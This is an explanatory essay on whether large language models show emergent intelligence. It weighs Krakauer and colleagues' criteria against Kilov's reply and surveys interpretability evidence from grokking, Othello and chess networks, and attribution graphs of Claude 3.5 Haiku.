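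About 8% of the wrong answers are the most relevant to emergent intelligence. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the detail on which the solution depended. A person who knows the riddle too well can make the same mistake, but it suggests that the model was relying on a remembered answer for those questions rather than a general method.

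## Can looking inside a model reveal intelligence?

Looking inside a model can show how it produced an answer, which the answer alone cannot. Researchers have found a compact method of addition in a small network, a record of the Othello board in a network trained only on lists of moves, and intermediate steps of reasoning in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Some of these findings are good evidence that models use general concepts, but the evidence comes from small networks or hand-picked examples. Nobody can yet measure how much of a large model's ability depends on such concepts.

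### Why behaviour is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a trained system. They distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" systems, order comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, although nothing designed or selected them to do so. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb order from rich surroundings.

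The difference matters because training adjusts every parameter of a network separately, whereas the atoms in a crystal are nearly identical. An impressive ability may be something the network took in from its data. In the extreme case, a model with a separate internal setting for every regularity in the world would behave perfectly without having formed a single general concept.

Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, but to establish this a researcher has to identify the mechanism as well as the result. In a flock of birds, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. These habits let the flock steer around obstacles. Someone who saw only the flock's path would not know whether it came from a few simple habits or from detailed instructions to each bird.

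Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and reserve the word "emergence" for systems that meet at least one of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence they cite from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | As the system grows, it reorganises in a way that allows a simpler description | A network formed new internal structure for syntax as its loss fell |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly to a new organisation, as water does when it freezes | Test scores sometimes jump, but this may not reflect any change inside |
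| Compression | The system uses compact internal representations to do its task | The Othello network may do this |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of building blocks for describing its data | A few examples, mostly outside language |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Models that learned from text could extend the behaviour of changing numerical systems, but many other abilities proved fragile |

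Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models have at best shown emergent capabilities, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven. Their standard for intelligence is doing "more with less", as people do when they teach each other mathematics with a few drawings. They also cite an experiment in which humans and monkeys learned pairs of symbols by trial and error, and both developed the same pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Humans could form this pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has shown that instruction can reorganise a language model in this way.

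This standard is stricter for models than for people. Apart from a few such experiments, the evidence for emergent intelligence in humans is what they say and do. The contrast between sources of order does not justify treating models differently, because brains are also knowledge-in systems. Models may have seen the answers in training, which is a better reason for the stricter standard, but it justifies giving their behaviour less weight, not ignoring it.

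### Are human experts any different?

Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human intelligence would fail the same standard. In a 1980 experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory exercise, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone succeeded.

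Experts' skills can be just as narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones did. Kilov thinks experts seem flexible mainly because they have met so many situations and have a separate routine for each. He concludes that an "archipelago of experts", an AI system made of millions of specialised modules, should count as generally intelligent too.

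This argument concerns what intelligence requires and does not show that language models have general concepts. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a case of emergent intelligence. His tumour example also partly supports Krakauer and colleagues, because people who had not noticed the analogy between warfare and medicine could use it after a short hint. But hints do not always work so well. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, only 50% to 68% of students succeeded even when told exactly which numbers corresponded.

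Kilov also suggests that scientists who find several unifying principles may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each tossed a coin 20 times, about 200 would get 15 or more heads by chance, though Kilov puts the number of people at about ten. But a principle found by luck is just as general, and a person who applies it to many problems is still doing more with less.

### Do the results of 2026 change the verdict?

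Krakauer and colleagues completed their paper in September 2025, before the wave of AI proofs in mathematics. One of their doubts was that models might rely on memorised answers, but memorisation cannot explain a proof that nobody had written before. They also compared language models to a vast collection of calculators, in contrast to a mathematician who uses a few ideas in many places. Roman Sauer recognised one technique in the October proofs of two very different problems, and those proofs look more like the mathematician's work.

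But a system could produce the same proofs by storing thousands of published techniques and trying many of them on each problem. It would be doing "more with more", and Kilov's archipelago could probably do it too. The models may also have succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by trying many stored techniques.

The results therefore make emergent intelligence more likely but don't prove it. They are strong evidence of generalisation, the last of the five conditions, but show little about how compact the models' methods are. Researchers have to examine the methods themselves to find that out.

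### How a small network learned to add

The clearest example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small network that learned modular addition. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its parameters and internal activity. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The clock in this study had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

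The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation:

1. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle. For the number *a*, the angle is 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how far each step turns.
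2. It combines the rotations for *a* and *b* into a rotation for *a* + *b*, using standard rules of trigonometry. Since a full turn leads back to the start, this handles the wrap-around at 113 automatically.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It repeats this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

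One value of *k* would not be enough. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

To check that the network used this method, the researchers removed parts of its calculation. Removing any of the five waves made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except those waves reduced its loss by 70%, so the other parts had been making its predictions worse.

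They could then follow the method as it formed by measuring the network's loss in two ways. The loss on the training sums with the five waves removed rose as the network came to depend on those waves, and the loss with only those waves left in fell as the method improved.

| Passes through the training data | What happened inside | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums | Low |
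| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually formed | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network discarded the memorised answers | Rose to nearly 100% |

The general method had therefore formed well before it showed in the test score. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, pushed the network towards it. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than a store of memorised answers, so it eventually replaced the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network never switched.

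A developer could not have used these measures as an early warning, because both depend on the five values of *k*, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. Another training run might not produce the same method, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different methods.

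The network meets the compression condition, and arguably the novel bases condition, because it replaced thousands of memorised sums with five waves. But it can only add, so it lacks the breadth that emergent intelligence requires.

### The board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a richer task, the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as "E3", with no description of the board or the rules.

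The network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained a second network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The second network chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, although some of the test games began with the move excluded from its training.

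They then looked for the board inside the network with a "probe", a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. At the point in the network where it worked best, the probe misidentified a square's contents 1.7% of the time. A similar probe on an untrained network had an error rate of about 26%, so the first probe was not simply computing the board itself.

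A network might contain a record of the board without using it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the record in the middle of the calculation, for example by turning a white disc black, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They did this in 2,000 cases:

| Type of altered board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
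| Possible in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An error is a legal move that the network missed or an illegal one that it included. The network followed the altered record almost perfectly, even for boards that could never have appeared in its training. This test seems to be strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, although Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for this "weak".

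Later work made the record look even simpler. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", instead of "black", "white" or "empty". Using this scheme, researchers could edit the network's record of the board by addition and subtraction.

Krakauer and colleagues have a better objection, about how the network works out the board. They cite a study that found it uses a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. One rule might be that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This rule would apply only to that part of the board and would sometimes be wrong, so other rules would have to correct it. A person needs only one rule about trapped lines, which works anywhere on the board.

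The network thus seems to keep a compact record of the board but to produce it through a sprawling process. It counts as an example of compression if a researcher examines the record, but not if they examine the process.

Some game-playing networks do more than apply rules of thumb to the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

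### Tracing a large model's reasoning

Large language models are harder to study because a single unit in the network often has several unrelated functions. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by building a second, more readable model that imitates the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a small language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

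Their readable model has 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features affected which others on the way to the answer. They then test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

In one example, the model was asked to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, in which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, so the model had not relied only on a memorised link between the two cities. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the features for "capital" worked just as well with another state. The graph also contained a direct link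 from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending with "habit". They also inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they studied.

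The findings about addition are more relevant to breadth. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the total was near 92, separately worked out that the last digit must be 5, and combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one. That account was wrong, so asking a model about its methods can't replace looking inside it.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that did not look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The original feature also helped predict the times of astronomical measurements and the figures in a table of costs.

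Here the model uses one internal part for many kinds of problem, as Krakauer and colleagues' definition requires. But that part is equivalent to only one entry in an addition table, and the model needs many others like it. The rotation method is more economical because it handles every pair of numbers in the same way.

Other features worked across languages. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features each time. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages, although they had to make the new features several times stronger than normal. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that concepts become more general as models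 improve.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents possible evidence that a model has a special set of internal representations it can report and use in reasoning, while most of its processing goes on separately. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) says the researchers found these representations by measuring how each part of the model's internal activity affects what it is likely to say later, averaged over many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control.

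The comparison has led to a debate about consciousness, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* A shared workspace matters for intelligence because it could let many different tasks draw on the same concepts. But it could also hold the results of thousands of narrow rules, so finding one does not show that the model's methods are general.

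### General concepts and rules of thumb together

In nearly every prompt they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore argue that asking whether a model understands is too crude. They suggest asking which mechanism handles a particular task, and distinguish three kinds of understanding:

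- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The Othello network's record of the board seems to fit this description.
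- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with one compact rule, as the addition network did.

All three can exist alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb. This is enough to reject the view that language models are like Block's lookup machine. But finding a general concept at work in one task is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next, where it may rely on a shortcut.

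The same mixture weakens one of Krakauer and colleagues' arguments. They quote Lindsey and colleagues on the "massive complexity" of the model's mechanisms, and compare these to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in a needlessly complicated way. But much of this complexity comes from routine work, such as recognising that a question is about numbers and that the answer should be a number. A compact concept could still do the most important part of the task. A complete account of a person's brain activity while doing a simple sum would presumably be very complicated too.

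### Why this is not yet a general test

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The 25% therefore measures how often the method works, not how often the model uses general concepts.

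Failing to find a general concept is also weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the method may have missed it. The readable model can split one concept into several features, which makes a general mechanism look like several narrow ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they found as a minimum. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, and an important step in the "opposite of small" example depended on this.

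The graph can also produce false positives, because it describes the readable model and not the original. Changing features in the original is a good check, but researchers have to do it separately for each claim. They also decide how to group and name the features. A label such as "Texas" can hide details, since one of the features in that group responds mainly to the state's laws and government.

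An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and longer to test it. Each graph explains the choice of a single word or number, but a model may write many thousands of words while working on a proof. Other models can now do some of the labelling. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups features automatically, has a language model describe them, and checks the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labelling. Automated labelling should make it practical to study many more prompts, but it will not recover anything the graphs leave out.

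Tracing also requires access to a model's parameters, so an independent examiner can trace only models whose parameters are open, but can run a Turing test or a benchmark on almost any public model.

Even a perfect tracing method would need a scoring rule, and Krakauer and colleagues do not say how compact a concept must be, or how many kinds of problem it must help to solve, for a system to have emergent intelligence. Researchers could begin by choosing a varied set of tasks in advance, finding the features that matter in each, and measuring how often the same features appear across tasks. They would also need a human result for comparison, but nobody can trace a person's reasoning in this detail. If Kilov is right about experts, people might score lower than Krakauer and colleagues expect.
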